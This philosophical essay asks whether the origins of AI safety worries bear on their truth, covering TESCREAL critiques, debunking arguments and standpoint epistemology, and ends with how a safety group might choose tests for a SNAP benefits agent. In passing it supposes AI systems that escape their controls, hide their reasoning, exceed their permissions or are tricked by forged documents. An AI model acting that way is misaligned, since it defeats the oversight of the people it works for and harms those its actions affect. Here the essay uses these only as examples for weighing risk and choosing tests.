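People can disagree about acceptable risk without disagreeing about any facts. Imagine a new AI system with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and, if it doesn't, a 50 percent chance of curing a disease that will otherwise kill a particular woman within a year. Using it raises her chance of survival from almost nothing to about 50 percent, so she has reason to want it used if she cares only about her own survival. For a healthy man, it only adds danger. Both of them may understand the system perfectly. She has a claim to a say in the decision, but that doesn't mean she knows more about the risk. She might also want something that critics of AI companies oppose, since people with poor health care could have more to gain from faster progress than the researchers who want to slow it down.

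Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree on some priorities, such as making financial models resist manipulation and driverless cars obey speed limits. She also proposes that companies report failures and near misses, as airlines do. People who notice a fault early would then have somewhere to report it. Agreeing on these measures would not settle whether to train a more powerful model next year, and the disputed probability is hard to ignore in that decision.

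## Does it matter who is worried when judging whether the worry is right?

Some critics of AI safety respond to predictions of catastrophe by explaining why certain people believe them, rather than by disputing the probability. They point to the movements those people came from or the sort of men they are. Such an explanation can be accurate whether or not those people are right, though it sometimes gives a reason to doubt them.

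### The TESCREAL argument

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru. They kept having to list the same overlapping movements after people's names, so Torres combined the initials. Transhumanism comes first, followed by three variants: Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement; singularitarianism, whose followers expect self-improving AI to transform the world; and cosmism, whose followers look forward to minds spreading through space and re-engineering it. The rest are Rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

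Torres sets out the genealogy in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* and, with Gebru, in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It runs roughly like this:

1. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. Some of them saw no reason to stop at the best possible human, and they developed transhumanism. Torres's main example is the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
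2. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies promised to change people without waiting generations. Torres calls this the second wave of eugenics. Modern transhumanism grew out of it around 1990.
3. People from that movement and its offshoots inspired, funded or founded companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. They also pioneered AI safety.

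Torres thinks the old preoccupations survived the journey. In an early paper on existential risk, for example, Nick Bostrom listed the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and gradually make the species "less brainy". (He went on to say that IQ scores had in fact been rising.)

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres argue in their 2024 paper that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps the movement evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised people. They want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and work instead on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. So their main target is the race to build AGI, and they criticise AI safety as part of the same movement.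 Silva and Oduro use the genealogy more directly against safety research, to explain why its idea of catastrophe leaves out harm to Black people.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very odd, and they may not notice that these are controversial. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists mostly disagree about facts, since whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within 30 years.

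### Are powerful men afraid of themselves?

Kielos-Marçal (2024), in *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence*, argues that men like Elon Musk assume a superintelligent machine would do what they would do in its place, which is to conquer everything around it. She argues that people who see all relationships as domination can imagine AI only as a servant or a master. They also picture the first tool as a spear, although archaeologists increasingly think that women invented sharpened sticks for gathering food. She thinks this view leaves governments to choose between not regulating AI and banning it, and neither helps them deal with the biased or intrusive software already in use.

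Other versions of the argument concern money and comfort. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and argues that their warnings turn questions about corporate accountability into abstract puzzles. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports the claim that elites fear extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first.

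The obvious reply from the people Kielos-Marçal criticises is that their argument doesn't assume the machine wants to dominate. Bostrom's paperclip maker has no goal beyond making paperclips. Kielos-Marçal herself remarks that the imagined machines act on a single abstract principle and not from desire or violence, but she takes this as a further symptom of the men's anxieties.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is more careful. He traces speculation about AI to science fiction and religious longing, but he also argues against it directly. He notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about systems that pursue their objectives too simplistically, not about any will to power. He reads Bostrom as assuming that intelligent beings tend to dominate, and he sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's defenders would reply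 that it wouldn't have to, since control could be useful for achieving almost any goal. That reply may be wrong, but we can judge it by examining software and goals, without knowing anything about Musk's character.

### A snake and a stuck thermometer

The chemist August Kekulé said he had thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream is a poor reason either to accept or to reject the structure. Chemists accept it because it fits how benzene behaves. Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery* (how someone came up with an idea) from the *context of justification* (the reasons for accepting it). A person who rejects a claim merely because of where it came from commits the *genetic fallacy*.

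Some criticism of AI safety is plainly an attack on character. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a critic who called the field's work a comic-book villain's plot by America's financial elite, and reasonably classifies this as such an attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligence would kill us all. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sensibly argues that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

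But the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. Suppose a man believes it is 20°C outside because his thermometer reads 20, and then he learns that the needle has been stuck there for years. It may be 20°C, but he no longer has any reason to think so, because the thermometer would have read 20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call an argument like this a *debunking argument*. To work, it has to show that the process behind a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and that the person has no other good grounds for it, since a second, working thermometer would make the stuck one irrelevant. Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unsupported, not that it is false.

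The same applies to testimony. Suppose a listener thinks a planned AI system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and then an expert warns that it is.

| How often the expert would raise the alarm | Chance of danger after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time if the system is dangerous, 10% if it is safe | 50% |
| 90% if dangerous, 60% if safe | 14% |
| 90% either way | 10% |

An expert who would raise the alarm whether or not there was a danger is like the stuck thermometer, and the listener should ignore his alarm. She should then return to her earlier estimate of 10 percent, not drop to zero. If the expert gives her an argument she can check herself, she can judge it without trusting him.

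### Would they have believed it anyway?

The TESCREAL argument works fairly well against one belief, that superintelligence is coming soon. According to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that machines would overtake human intelligence in 2021, and later that his own team would probably build a superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. He had very little evidence at the time, so these predictions probably rested largely on hope, and his word on dates deserves little weight. His record doesn't undermine forecasts that other people base on the performance of current systems. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) also points out that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

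The argument is much weaker against the belief that superintelligence would be dangerous. By Torres's own account, the same movements produced both Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks the probability of doom is very low and once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Their shared origin can't explain why Yudkowsky expects a catastrophe and Andreessen doesn't. If anything, people who hoped that superintelligence would make them immortal had a motive to believe it would be safe.

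Torres's own views are the best evidence that the genealogy of the worry doesn't settle whether it is right. Torres at first found the arguments somewhat convincing, but wrote in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* in June 2023 that there was no plausible account of how AGI could kill everyone. By October 2025, Torres agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence probably would kill everyone, while doubting that anyone was close to building one. Huxley's career was the same throughout, so it can't explain these changes. Torres changed position on the merits, which is how people should decide such a question.

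A critic could instead challenge the assumption that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, that superintelligence is possible. Perhaps transhumanists would have believed that whatever the evidence. But many people who aren't transhumanists now believe it too, and they can cite what AI systems have already done, which is evidence early transhumanists didn't have.

The projection argument is weaker. Kielos-Marçal gives no evidence about what Musk or anyone else would do with superintelligence, so her diagnosis is a guess. If it were right, men would probably fear AI more than women do. In Pew's survey of AI experts, men were considerably more optimistic than women, although the question was about AI in daily life, not extinction. Her explanation fits best when someone expects a machine to seize power only because clever creatures always do. That is a bad argument whoever makes it, because evolution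 shaped those creatures and not the machine. Kielos-Marçal also suggests that AI may have a form of intelligence entirely its own. This seems right, but it is as much a reason to distrust reassuring stories about AI as frightening ones.

### A hoax about feminist AI

*Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, a deliberately absurd version of the projection argument, was nearly published in an academic journal. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote it in 2018 under the name of an invented scholar, Stephanie Moore, as part of a project to get nonsense into journals they considered politically captured. The paper argues that white men fear a superintelligence will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. It proposes programming AI with plural and irrational kinds of knowledge and then putting it in charge of humanity.

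The hoaxers say the paper had passed a first round of review at *Feminist Theory* and was awaiting a decision when the project ended, and that the reviewers asked only for a shorter paper in the journal's style. That would be embarrassing for the reviewers, but the journal hadn't accepted the paper, and nobody sent a comparable hoax to journals in other fields. The hoax is almost no evidence about whether feminist epistemology has anything to offer AI safety. The hoaxers' insincerity doesn't refute the paper's thesis either, but the paper gives no good reason to think an irrational superintelligence would treat anyone better.

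### People with a reason to shrug

Anyone who asks whether worried people would worry whether or not the danger was real should ask the same kind of question about people who dismiss the worry. Marc Andreessen, for example, invests in AI companies and stands to lose money if governments slow them down. If he would call AI safe 95 percent of the time whether or not it was, his saying so is no reason to lower an estimate of the risk, though he may still be right.

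Some critics of AI safety have interests too. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru complained that effective altruists' money had become so central to AI that they were "preventing me from doing my job". Her grievance is fair, and it also gives her a reason to want their main worry to be wrong. People with no professional stake still don't want to die, which may make them slow to believe that AI could kill them.

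Noema's charge against company executives is hard to test this way because their interests give them reasons both to raise alarm and to play it down. Warning that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful and may lead to rules that keep smaller rivals out, but it may also lead to a ban. If an executive's interests could explain both an alarming speech and a soothing one, those interests are weak evidence about whether he believes what he says.

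### What the net misses

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Knowing about the mesh gives us good reason to suspect that there are smaller fish in the sea, though no reason to doubt that the ones in the net are fish.

The origins of AI safety more readily support the conclusion that its agenda leaves something out than the conclusion that its beliefs are false. People can test a belief about superintelligence by looking at the arguments and the evidence. They can't find what is missing from an agenda by inspecting the items on it, however sound those are, so it helps to know who drew it up and what they cared about. The claim about elites also works better as a criticism of the agenda. If most AI harms never reach a rich man, that could explain why he doesn't think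 about them, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely.

Torres's best points are of this kind. Torres complains that writing about humanity's long-term future hardly considers what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want from it. Torres also distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Yudkowsky has said that being replaced by a better organism doesn't trouble him and that he worries "the organism won't be better", though he has also said that sacrificing humanity for such successors isn't the choice we face. A researcher who shared his view might work hard on what values a successor should have and never ask how ordinary humans could keep a place in the world. Most people would consider that a serious omission, even if the researcher were right about every technical question.

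Still, a history of the field only suggests where to look for omitted harms. A company's safety framework may lack a threshold for discriminatory harm because its authors took their idea of catastrophe from transhumanists, or because the company's lawyers thought discrimination law already covered it. Someone has to check both that the harm is missing and why.

### Genealogy and standpoint

People often conflate the TESCREAL argument with standpoint theory because both set marginalised people's knowledge against a dominant way of thinking. Vervoort (2025), in *Standpoint Theory and Foucauldian Genealogical Critique*, distinguishes standpoint theory from what the French philosopher Michel Foucault called genealogies, histories of how certain ways of thinking gained authority and which kinds of knowledge they pushed aside. Standpoint theorists argue in the first person, from the situation of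 the people whose knowledge is at issue. Foucault also drew on marginalised people's knowledge, but he wrote in the third person, as an outsider.

A claimant who says "the city froze our payments and you never counted the evictions" is arguing from a standpoint, and has named a specific harm that someone can look up in the court records. A historian who traces how officials came to think of claimants as fraud risks is doing genealogy. This usefully shows that officials could have thought about claimants differently, but it may not uncover any evictions.

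Gebru and Torres mostly trace the origins of the ideas behind AI safety, although their personal histories matter to them. Torres spent years inside longtermism, and Gebru watched its supporters move from the fringe of her field to the centre of its funding. Their history of AI safety can give a research group reason to suspect that its list of problems is too short, but the group would do better to ask the claimant what the list should include.

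## Does the argument lead to relativism?

Suppose an AI safety group asks a benefits claimant and an engineer at an AI company what it should study. The claimant says wrongful denials of benefits, and the engineer says models that hide their reasoning. If what people know depends on their social position, it may seem that the group can only say that each answer is right for the person who gave it.

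That conclusion would be a kind of relativism. Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, borrows a definition from the philosopher Martin Kusch. Relativists about knowledge hold that a belief is justified only relative to some system of standards, that there is or could be more than one such system, and that people must not rank the systems. Kusch lists four versions of the ban on ranking, and two of them matter here:

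- *Equality*: all the systems are equally correct.
- *Non-neutrality*: people can rank the systems, but only by using the standards of one system or another.

Ashton thinks equality undermines itself, because anyone who declares all systems equally correct is judging them from outside every system. Non-neutrality doesn't have this problem.

Relativism of this kind is about justification, not truth. A medieval doctor may have had good reason, by the standards of his time, to bleed a patient, even if the bleeding killed her.

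Relativism is a much stronger claim than that every inquiry has a starting point. A detective starts with the witnesses she knows about and a hunch or two. Her starting point affects what she finds, but a fingerprint can still prove her wrong. Wylie thinks that there is no view from nowhere, and that relativism threatens standpoint theorists no more than it threatens anyone else who thinks social context affects knowledge.

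### The bias paradox

In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony described a tension in feminist criticism of science, which she called the *bias paradox*. Feminists had shown that sexist bias distorted research, which suggests that bias is bad. But many of them also denied that anyone can be unbiased, and wanted feminist values to guide research. This left it unclear on what grounds they could object to other people's biases.

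Kristina Rolin applied it to standpoint theory in *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006). It amounts to three claims that can't all be true:

1. All knowledge is partial, because the knower's social position shapes it.
2. We know that some standpoints are better than others.
3. Nobody can know that one standpoint is better than another without a standard that is not itself partial.

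If all knowledge is partial, nobody has an impartial standard, so nobody could know that some standpoints are better than others, as standpoint theorists say they do. *The Bias Paradox* (Engqvist 2020) points out that standpoint theorists avoid strict contradiction if they say only that some standpoints *are* better, without claiming to know it. But that wouldn't help a critic of AI safety. A group choosing its next project can't use the claim that some people understand AI's harms better than it does if nobody can tell who those people are.

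Relativists resolve the conflict between the three claims by denying that we know some standpoints are better, while people who believe in a view from nowhere deny that all knowledge is partial. Most standpoint theorists would rather keep both claims and reject the third, that judging one standpoint better than another requires an impartial standard. The third claim looks like the weakest, since clockmakers improved their clocks for centuries without a perfect clock to check them against.

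### The critics' case

Some critics think the problem is more serious than a puzzle about standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Susan Haack and Cassandra Pinnick among the leading outside critics of feminist epistemology. Their main charge is that feminist epistemologists confuse facts with values, and so will suppress truths that are awkward for feminism and promote falsehoods that help it. Pinnick has also questioned the historical evidence that diversity makes research communities better. Her challenge is fair, because anyone can collect success stories afterwards, and an able scientist with no feminist views might have made the same discoveries.

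Another objection is that standpoint theorists can't justify their ranking of standpoints even in principle. Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, retells a dilemma that the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh posed about how Marx knew that workers see capitalism most clearly. If Marx judged this from the workers' own point of view, he was reasoning in a circle, but if he already knew what capitalism was like without their point of view, he didn't need it.

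Defenders answer the charge about facts and values by saying they want research open to criticism from all sides, which rules out censorship. They can also offer some evidence. Wylie describes the archaeologist Joan Gero's 1993 study of research on the Paleoindians, early inhabitants of the Americas whom archaeologists had portrayed as specialist hunters of mammoth and bison. Men in the field mostly studied hunting weapons and butchery. Women mostly studied wear and residues on small stone tools, and they found signs of much more varied foraging. But colleagues cited women's work less than men's unless it had a male co-author, so this evidence went largely unnoticed. Archaeologists kept trying to explain what became of the big-game hunters after the big game died out. They should have been asking whether these people had ever depended on it so heavily.

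This is good evidence that social position can affect what a field notices, and it doesn't rest on feminist standards of proof, because anyone can examine the tools. It is weaker evidence for the benefits of an achieved standpoint. Wylie also surveyed the first major international conference on the archaeology of gender, held in 1989. Women gave 80 percent of the papers, although they made up 36 percent of the Society for American Archaeology at the time. But more than half of the women said they weren't feminists, and few of the participants knew much feminist scholarship. Wylie concludes that most drew on their situated knowledge as women in a field that men had dominated, without having a feminist standpoint. Pinnick could also ask how often such hunches turn out to be wrong, which neither case shows.

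### Truth or usefulness?

In 1997 the political theorist Susan Hekman raised the problem of relativism in the feminist journal *Signs*. If all knowledge comes from some social position, she asked in effect, why should anyone believe what feminists say from theirs? The journal printed replies by Nancy Hartsock, Patricia Hill Collins, Sandra Harding and Dorothy Smith.

In their replies to Hekman, "Truth or Justice?" and "Where's the Power?" respectively, Hartsock and Collins objected that she had turned a theory about power into a debate about truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartsock, Collins and Harding moved away from claiming that marginalised standpoints give better knowledge in general and towards claiming that they have practical advantages, such as helping people imagine and build a fairer society.

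This avoids the paradox at a high price. Suppose disabled people's groups say that a hiring program rejects disabled applicants unfairly. The claim might help them campaign even if it were false, but a company that found it to be false would have no reason to fix the program. Critics who want AI researchers to study a harm have to say that the harm is real. (They also have to say for whom a claim is useful, and groups may disagree about that too.)

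Smith preferred to treat standpoint theory as advice about where research should start. This advice doesn't imply that anyone's beliefs are better justified, so the paradox doesn't arise. But Wylie replies that the advice needs a reason. If marginalised people have no advantage in noticing anything, a researcher might as well start with company executives.

### When standpoints conflict

Hekman's question gets harder when there are many marginalised groups. Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that no single inequality underlies all the others, so women of different races and classes experience different kinds of oppression. Most standpoint theorists now accept that there are many standpoints. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this creates a dilemma, because people need shared experiences to form a standpoint, but focusing on what they share can hide important differences between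 them.

Imagine software that describes photographs to blind people. Some blind users want it to state the gender of the people in a picture, since sighted people can usually see that. Some trans people object, because the software guesses gender from appearance and will get theirs wrong. Both groups are marginalised, and both know something the developers probably don't.

But the two groups needn't disagree about any facts. The software's descriptions help blind users, and its guesses about gender humiliate some trans people. If the groups did disagree about a fact, such as how often the software guesses wrong, a test could settle it. The developers would still have to decide whose interests should give way, or whether the software could describe people's clothes and hair and let listeners guess for themselves. Standpoint theory gives the developers a reason to talk to both groups, but it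 doesn't provide a way to choose between their interests.

Another question is who qualifies for a hearing. In *Philosophy of Science*, a later survey of the field, Rolin discusses the philosopher Helen Longino's proposal that biased people can produce objective research if their community exposes all of it to criticism. Critics of the proposal worry that racist scientists, who may be a small minority in their field, could demand attention for their views in the name of diversity. But a group can be outnumbered without being marginalised. Longino also requires people to respond to criticism, so scientists who keep repeating a refuted claim break the rules that entitle them to a hearing.

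### What each answer gives up

Antony's own answer was to stop treating all bias as bad. Evidence alone never settles which theory to adopt, so researchers need some bias to get started and should study which biases lead to discoveries and which mislead. Cormick proposes something similar for standpoints. We can use findings that don't depend on a standpoint to see which kinds of groups have noticed important things, and rely on those groups to suggest where to look next. This avoids Parekh's dilemma because the groups' records are already known but their future discoveries aren't.

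Cormick's example is a set of mock-jury experiments by the psychologist Samuel Sommers. Half the juries were all white and half had both Black and white members. The mixed juries raised concerns about racism more often, and white jurors in them did so even more than Black jurors. This shows greater sensitivity to racism, though the concerns may not all have been correct. Cormick's answer also gives up the idea that people can justify beliefs about society *only* from a standpoint, since someone has to know independently that racism exists before they can credit a jury with noticing it. Losing that idea seems to matter little for more modest versions of the theory, but a lot for Marxists who held that all social science takes a class's side.

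Donna Haraway rejected relativism as another form of the "god trick", because someone who says that all views are equally good is claiming to have surveyed them all from no position in particular. Her argument works against equality, which Ashton criticizes in much the same way. It doesn't refute non-neutrality, because a person can admit to judging from a particular position and still judge. Haraway wanted people to take responsibility for the perspectives they adopt, but her approach gives up any fixed ranking of standpoints and doesn't tell a research group which to prefer.

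Wylie appeals to ordinary scientific virtues. A good account fits the evidence, is consistent with itself and with well-established knowledge, explains a lot, and holds up when researchers test it in different ways. Feminists and their opponents can both use these tests, and the old picture of the Paleoindians failed them. Wylie gives up any claim that marginalised groups have their own standards of proof, and leaves research to determine whether a group has an advantage on a given subject. The tests don't remove every disagreement, since researchers may weigh them differently. One might prefer a simple theory that is right about most people, and another a complicated one that is also right about small groups.

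Rolin's 2006 answer borrows the philosopher Michael Williams's view that people are entitled to some beliefs by default, but must defend or change them when given a good reason for doubt. A team studying fraud-detection software might assume that the city's address records are accurate. If claimants show that their warning letters went to old addresses, the team can no longer assume this. Both sides can then judge the dispute using beliefs that neither currently has reason to doubt, even if those beliefs are not free of all social influence.

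Rolin gives up any guarantee that well-defended beliefs are true. Engqvist reports the objection that such justification may have no proper connection to reality, which is a serious problem for a field with a narrow membership. If no claimant ever talks to the team, nobody challenges the address records, and the team remains entitled to its mistaken belief. Engqvist instead calls a belief *subjectively* justified if it fits a person's other beliefs, and *objectively* justified only if that fit also tends to lead to the truth. Two people who disagree can then both be subjectively justified when only one of them is objectively justified. This shows that the theory is consistent, but it doesn't help them find out which of them that is.

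Ashton accepts relativism in its non-neutral form. If all justification depends on socially situated perspectives, then so does the justification for ranking those perspectives. A standpoint theorist can still say that marginalised people know better about some things, but she too speaks from a socially situated perspective. Ashton adds that dominant groups can't use this to dismiss marginalised people's claims as "merely relative", because their own claims are relative too.

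This position is consistent, but it is of little use to anyone who wants to change an opponent's mind. As Cormick objects, if only people who already hold a standpoint can see that it is better, its superiority gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. An AI company could reply that its engineers rank highest from its own perspective, and Ashton could say only that the company is wrong from hers.

Critics of AI safety don't need the premise that leads Ashton to relativism. Engqvist follows Ashton and Robin McKenna in distinguishing two ways that social position might matter. It might affect which evidence people come across and look for, or it might determine what counts as evidence for them. If it affects only which evidence they come across and look for, people can learn from one another, and the threat of relativism mostly disappears. The weaker standpoint claims require only this first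 kind of influence. They say that AI safety researchers seldom think of some harms and that other people would think of them sooner.

### Two groups with opposite rankings

A foundation can pay for either an audit of software that decides who gets benefits or tests of ways to keep control of future AI systems. A claimants' association prefers the audit, and a safety lab prefers the tests.

Suppose they agree that the audits would prevent 100,000 wrongful denials of benefits, and that a serious loss of control would kill a million people. They still disagree about two things:

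- **How much the control project would help.** The lab thinks it would lower the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000, which is worth 1,000 lives on average. The association thinks it would be 1 in 100,000, or 10 lives.
- **How bad a wrongful denial is.** The lab considers 500 denials as bad as one death, so it values the audits at 200 lives. The association considers 50 denials as bad as one death, so it values them at 2,000.

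| | Lab's values (audits worth 200 lives) | Association's values (audits worth 2,000 lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's forecast (control worth 1,000 lives) | Control first | Audits first |
| Association's forecast (control worth 10 lives) | Audits first | Audits first |

If the association's forecast is right, the lab should change its ranking without changing its values. If the lab's forecast is right, the two will still disagree, and the lab would be wrong to think the disagreement exists because the association hadn't understood the risk.

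The forecast concerns a factual question, and the answer isn't relative just because nobody can give it precisely yet. The far side of the Moon had craters in 1950, before anyone had seen it.

The disagreement about denials is also partly factual. If the city's records showed that 1 denial in 250 led to a death, then 500 denials would include two deaths, and the lab could no longer treat 500 denials as equal to one death. Claimants may well be the ones who think to check. Rolin describes Elizabeth Anderson's view that experience can count as evidence for or against a value judgement, and this seems right for a judgement about how bad it is to lose one's income. But evidence may not resolve the whole disagreement. The association might think that a harm matters more when it falls on people who are already badly off, and death records can't settle whether it does. Rolin also reports Miriam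 Solomon's warning that testing values against evidence shows whether they are fruitful in research, not whether they are morally right.

The two groups could also agree on the facts but disagree about the *burden of proof*, or how much evidence people need before they act. Doctors sometimes stop a drug trial early because waiting for the usual level of certainty would do patients too much harm. Suppose both groups think there is a 5 percent chance that a new AI system could escape its controls, and they must advise whether to delay its release. If one group thinks missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, it will favor a delay whenever the chance is above 1 percent. If the other thinks it would be only 4 times as bad, it will favor a delay only when the chance is above 20 percent. So one group can reasonably recommend delaying the system and the other releasing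 it, although they agree on how likely it is to escape.

People often demand stronger evidence for other people's worries than for their own. The lab might want a large study before it believes benefits software is biased, yet ask governments to act on a 5 percent chance of losing control. It could justify this by the size of the possible disaster, but then it should say how much worse it thinks a missed disaster would be. The association should do the same if it wants the city to switch off its software after a handful of complaints.

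None of this requires relativism about knowledge. Differences in values don't imply it, and people who disagree about values can still think one of them is mistaken. Relativism would arise if the association trusted only claimants' testimony, the lab trusted only test scores, and neither could give the other any reason to trust its kind of evidence. Real groups rarely disagree so completely about evidence. Both the association and the lab would accept a death certificate. The lab could also invite claimants to question its tests, and the association could let the lab check complaints against the city's records.

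## What would Harding's "strong objectivity" ask of an AI safety research group?

A claimants' association and a safety lab can settle many factual disputes by checking each other's evidence, but not questions neither has asked. Sandra Harding proposed strong objectivity largely to deal with this problem.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose 1,000 people who qualify for food benefits start an application with an AI agent. A hundred give up partway, and the agent wrongly rejects 36 of the 900 who finish. A lab that tests the agent only on completed applications will find an error rate of 4 percent, although 13.6 percent of the applicants went without benefits they qualified for. Another lab can catch a miscount by repeating the study, but if twenty labs all leave out the people who gave up, they will only grow more confident in the 4 percent figure.

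Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that repeating a study removes values that differ between researchers, because one team's quirks stand out against the other teams' results. Repetition can't reveal or remove values that all the researchers share. Some feminist scientists blamed sexist findings on careless work and thought stricter use of existing methods would prevent them. Harding thought carelessness was only part of the problem, because careful researchers can still share a blind spot.

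Wylie gives an example from psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg worked out his stages of moral development from interviews with boys only. When girls' answers didn't fit the stages, he took this as a sign that girls matured more slowly. Other psychologists could have applied his stages very carefully to more girls and reached the same conclusion. Carol Gilligan asked instead whether the stages were wrong. (Her own theory later drew sharp criticism too, partly because it neglected race and class.)

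Shared assumptions do the most damage when researchers choose a problem, because later tests can only refute hypotheses that somebody has proposed. Harding complains that scientists usually apply their methods only after making this choice, as if the choice itself couldn't be examined rationally. She notes that by 1989 even the National Academy of Sciences counted decisions about which problems to pursue among the methods of science.

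Harding's remedy is for researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people and to study themselves as critically as they study anything else. Those lives provide the problems and the agenda, "not the solutions". For example, a claimant's experience might lead a researcher to ask why so many people give up on their applications, and the answer might be in a contract that pays the software company for each application it closes.

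Anyone can start from the lives of a group they don't belong to. Harding points out that Hegel wasn't a slave, and that Marx, Engels and Lukács didn't do the factory work they based their theories on. But she expects more of such people than the reading and listening that Tilton recommends. They also have to take risks for the group's causes and look for ways they contribute to its disadvantages.

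Harding calls the second part "strong reflexivity". A safety group that looks for social causes of claimants' distrust of an AI agent should also look for social causes of its own trust in completed applications as data. Perhaps the company supplies its logs in that form, or the papers everyone in the group read as students used the same kind of data.

Harding also denies that good research has to be neutral. In *Strong objectivity* (1995), she calls neutrality an obstacle when distorting interests have shaped a project from the start, and in her 1993 chapter she claims that values that advance democracy have led to less distorted beliefs than other values have. A safety group doesn't have to accept that big historical claim. Harding considers a milder proposal, which keeps the ideal of neutrality and simply extends scientific method to the choice of problems. She rejects it, partly because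 it suggests that ideas can be independent of their historical context, but a group that preferred it could follow all the same steps.

### Longino's four norms

Harding asks where questions start. Helen Longino, whom Harding classes as a feminist empiricist, is more concerned with what a community does with criticism afterwards. In her 2002 book *The Fate of Knowledge*, she sets out four norms that make a community's research objective:

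- **Venues for criticism.** People need recognised places to publish objections, and the community should value criticism about as highly as original research.
- **Uptake.** Members have to respond to criticism, and their beliefs should change over time because of it.
- **Public standards.** Critics and defenders need standards they can both appeal to, though anyone may criticise the standards too.
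- **Tempered equality of authority.** An argument shouldn't win because the person making it has power. The equality is "tempered" because people do differ in knowledge and skill.

A safety group could follow these norms by publishing its planned tests before running them, replying to every serious objection, explaining what makes a failure worth testing, and considering a junior colleague's argument as seriously as the director's.

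The group could do all this without hearing from a claimant. Harding objects that ordinary science removes only the values that differ among people the community already counts as competent critics. Longino partly answers this by asking communities to cultivate dissent, not just tolerate it, but her norms don't specify where to look for dissenters. Harding does specify this, but she gives less help with judging whether a question from a marginalised person's life is a good one. A group would do well to look for questions as Harding suggests, then subject them to the kind of criticism Longino describes.

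### Where is it safe to stop?

People often compare AI safety to car safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Ralph Nader's 1960s criticism of carmakers to AI (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). The paper calls for regulation that makes companies better at noticing harm, and asks engineers to judge a system's safety in the setting where people use it.

Becerra Sandoval and Jing (2025), in *Rethinking AI Safety*, use other parts of the history of driving, including the Green Book, a guide to places that would serve Black motorists in the segregated United States. A seat belt protects a driver in a crash but doesn't help him find a town where he can safely spend the night. Black drivers had to plan every long trip around that danger, but an engineer who started from the car would probably never have thought of it.

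Becerra Sandoval and Jing also discuss the Pan-American Highway and the Virgen del Carmen, the patron saint of transport workers. They argue that safety is something people feel and practise as well as something engineers measure, and that people living with danger have the knowledge to create their own protections when changes to the system aren't enough. The Green Book supports this well, but the saint supports it less well, because a driver can feel protected on a road that is as dangerous as ever. Even the Green Book helped people get around segregation without ending it. Similarly, a guide to help claimants get past a faulty AI agent would be useful, but somebody would still have to fix the agent.

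### Choosing tests for a benefits agent

A group could turn strong objectivity into these steps:

1. Write down the failures it would test by default.
2. Work out who suffers from each kind of failure, including people missing from the data.
3. Find out what those people ask.
4. Identify the assumptions of its own that their questions expose.
5. Choose tests from both sources.
6. Say in advance what would show that the exercise added nothing.

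A safety group of ten people might have money for six tests of an agent that takes applications for SNAP, the main food-benefit programme in the United States. Published research suggests which tests it might choose by default. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent has to decide whether someone qualifies for a programme after as few turns of conversation as possible. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) starts from payment errors, a problem that matters to the agencies. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions audits of eligibility calculators and of a chatbot for unemployment insurance, and a randomised trial of a chatbot for caseworkers. The group might add safety tests of its own, such as whether a forged document can trick the agent or whether the agent exceeds its permissions.

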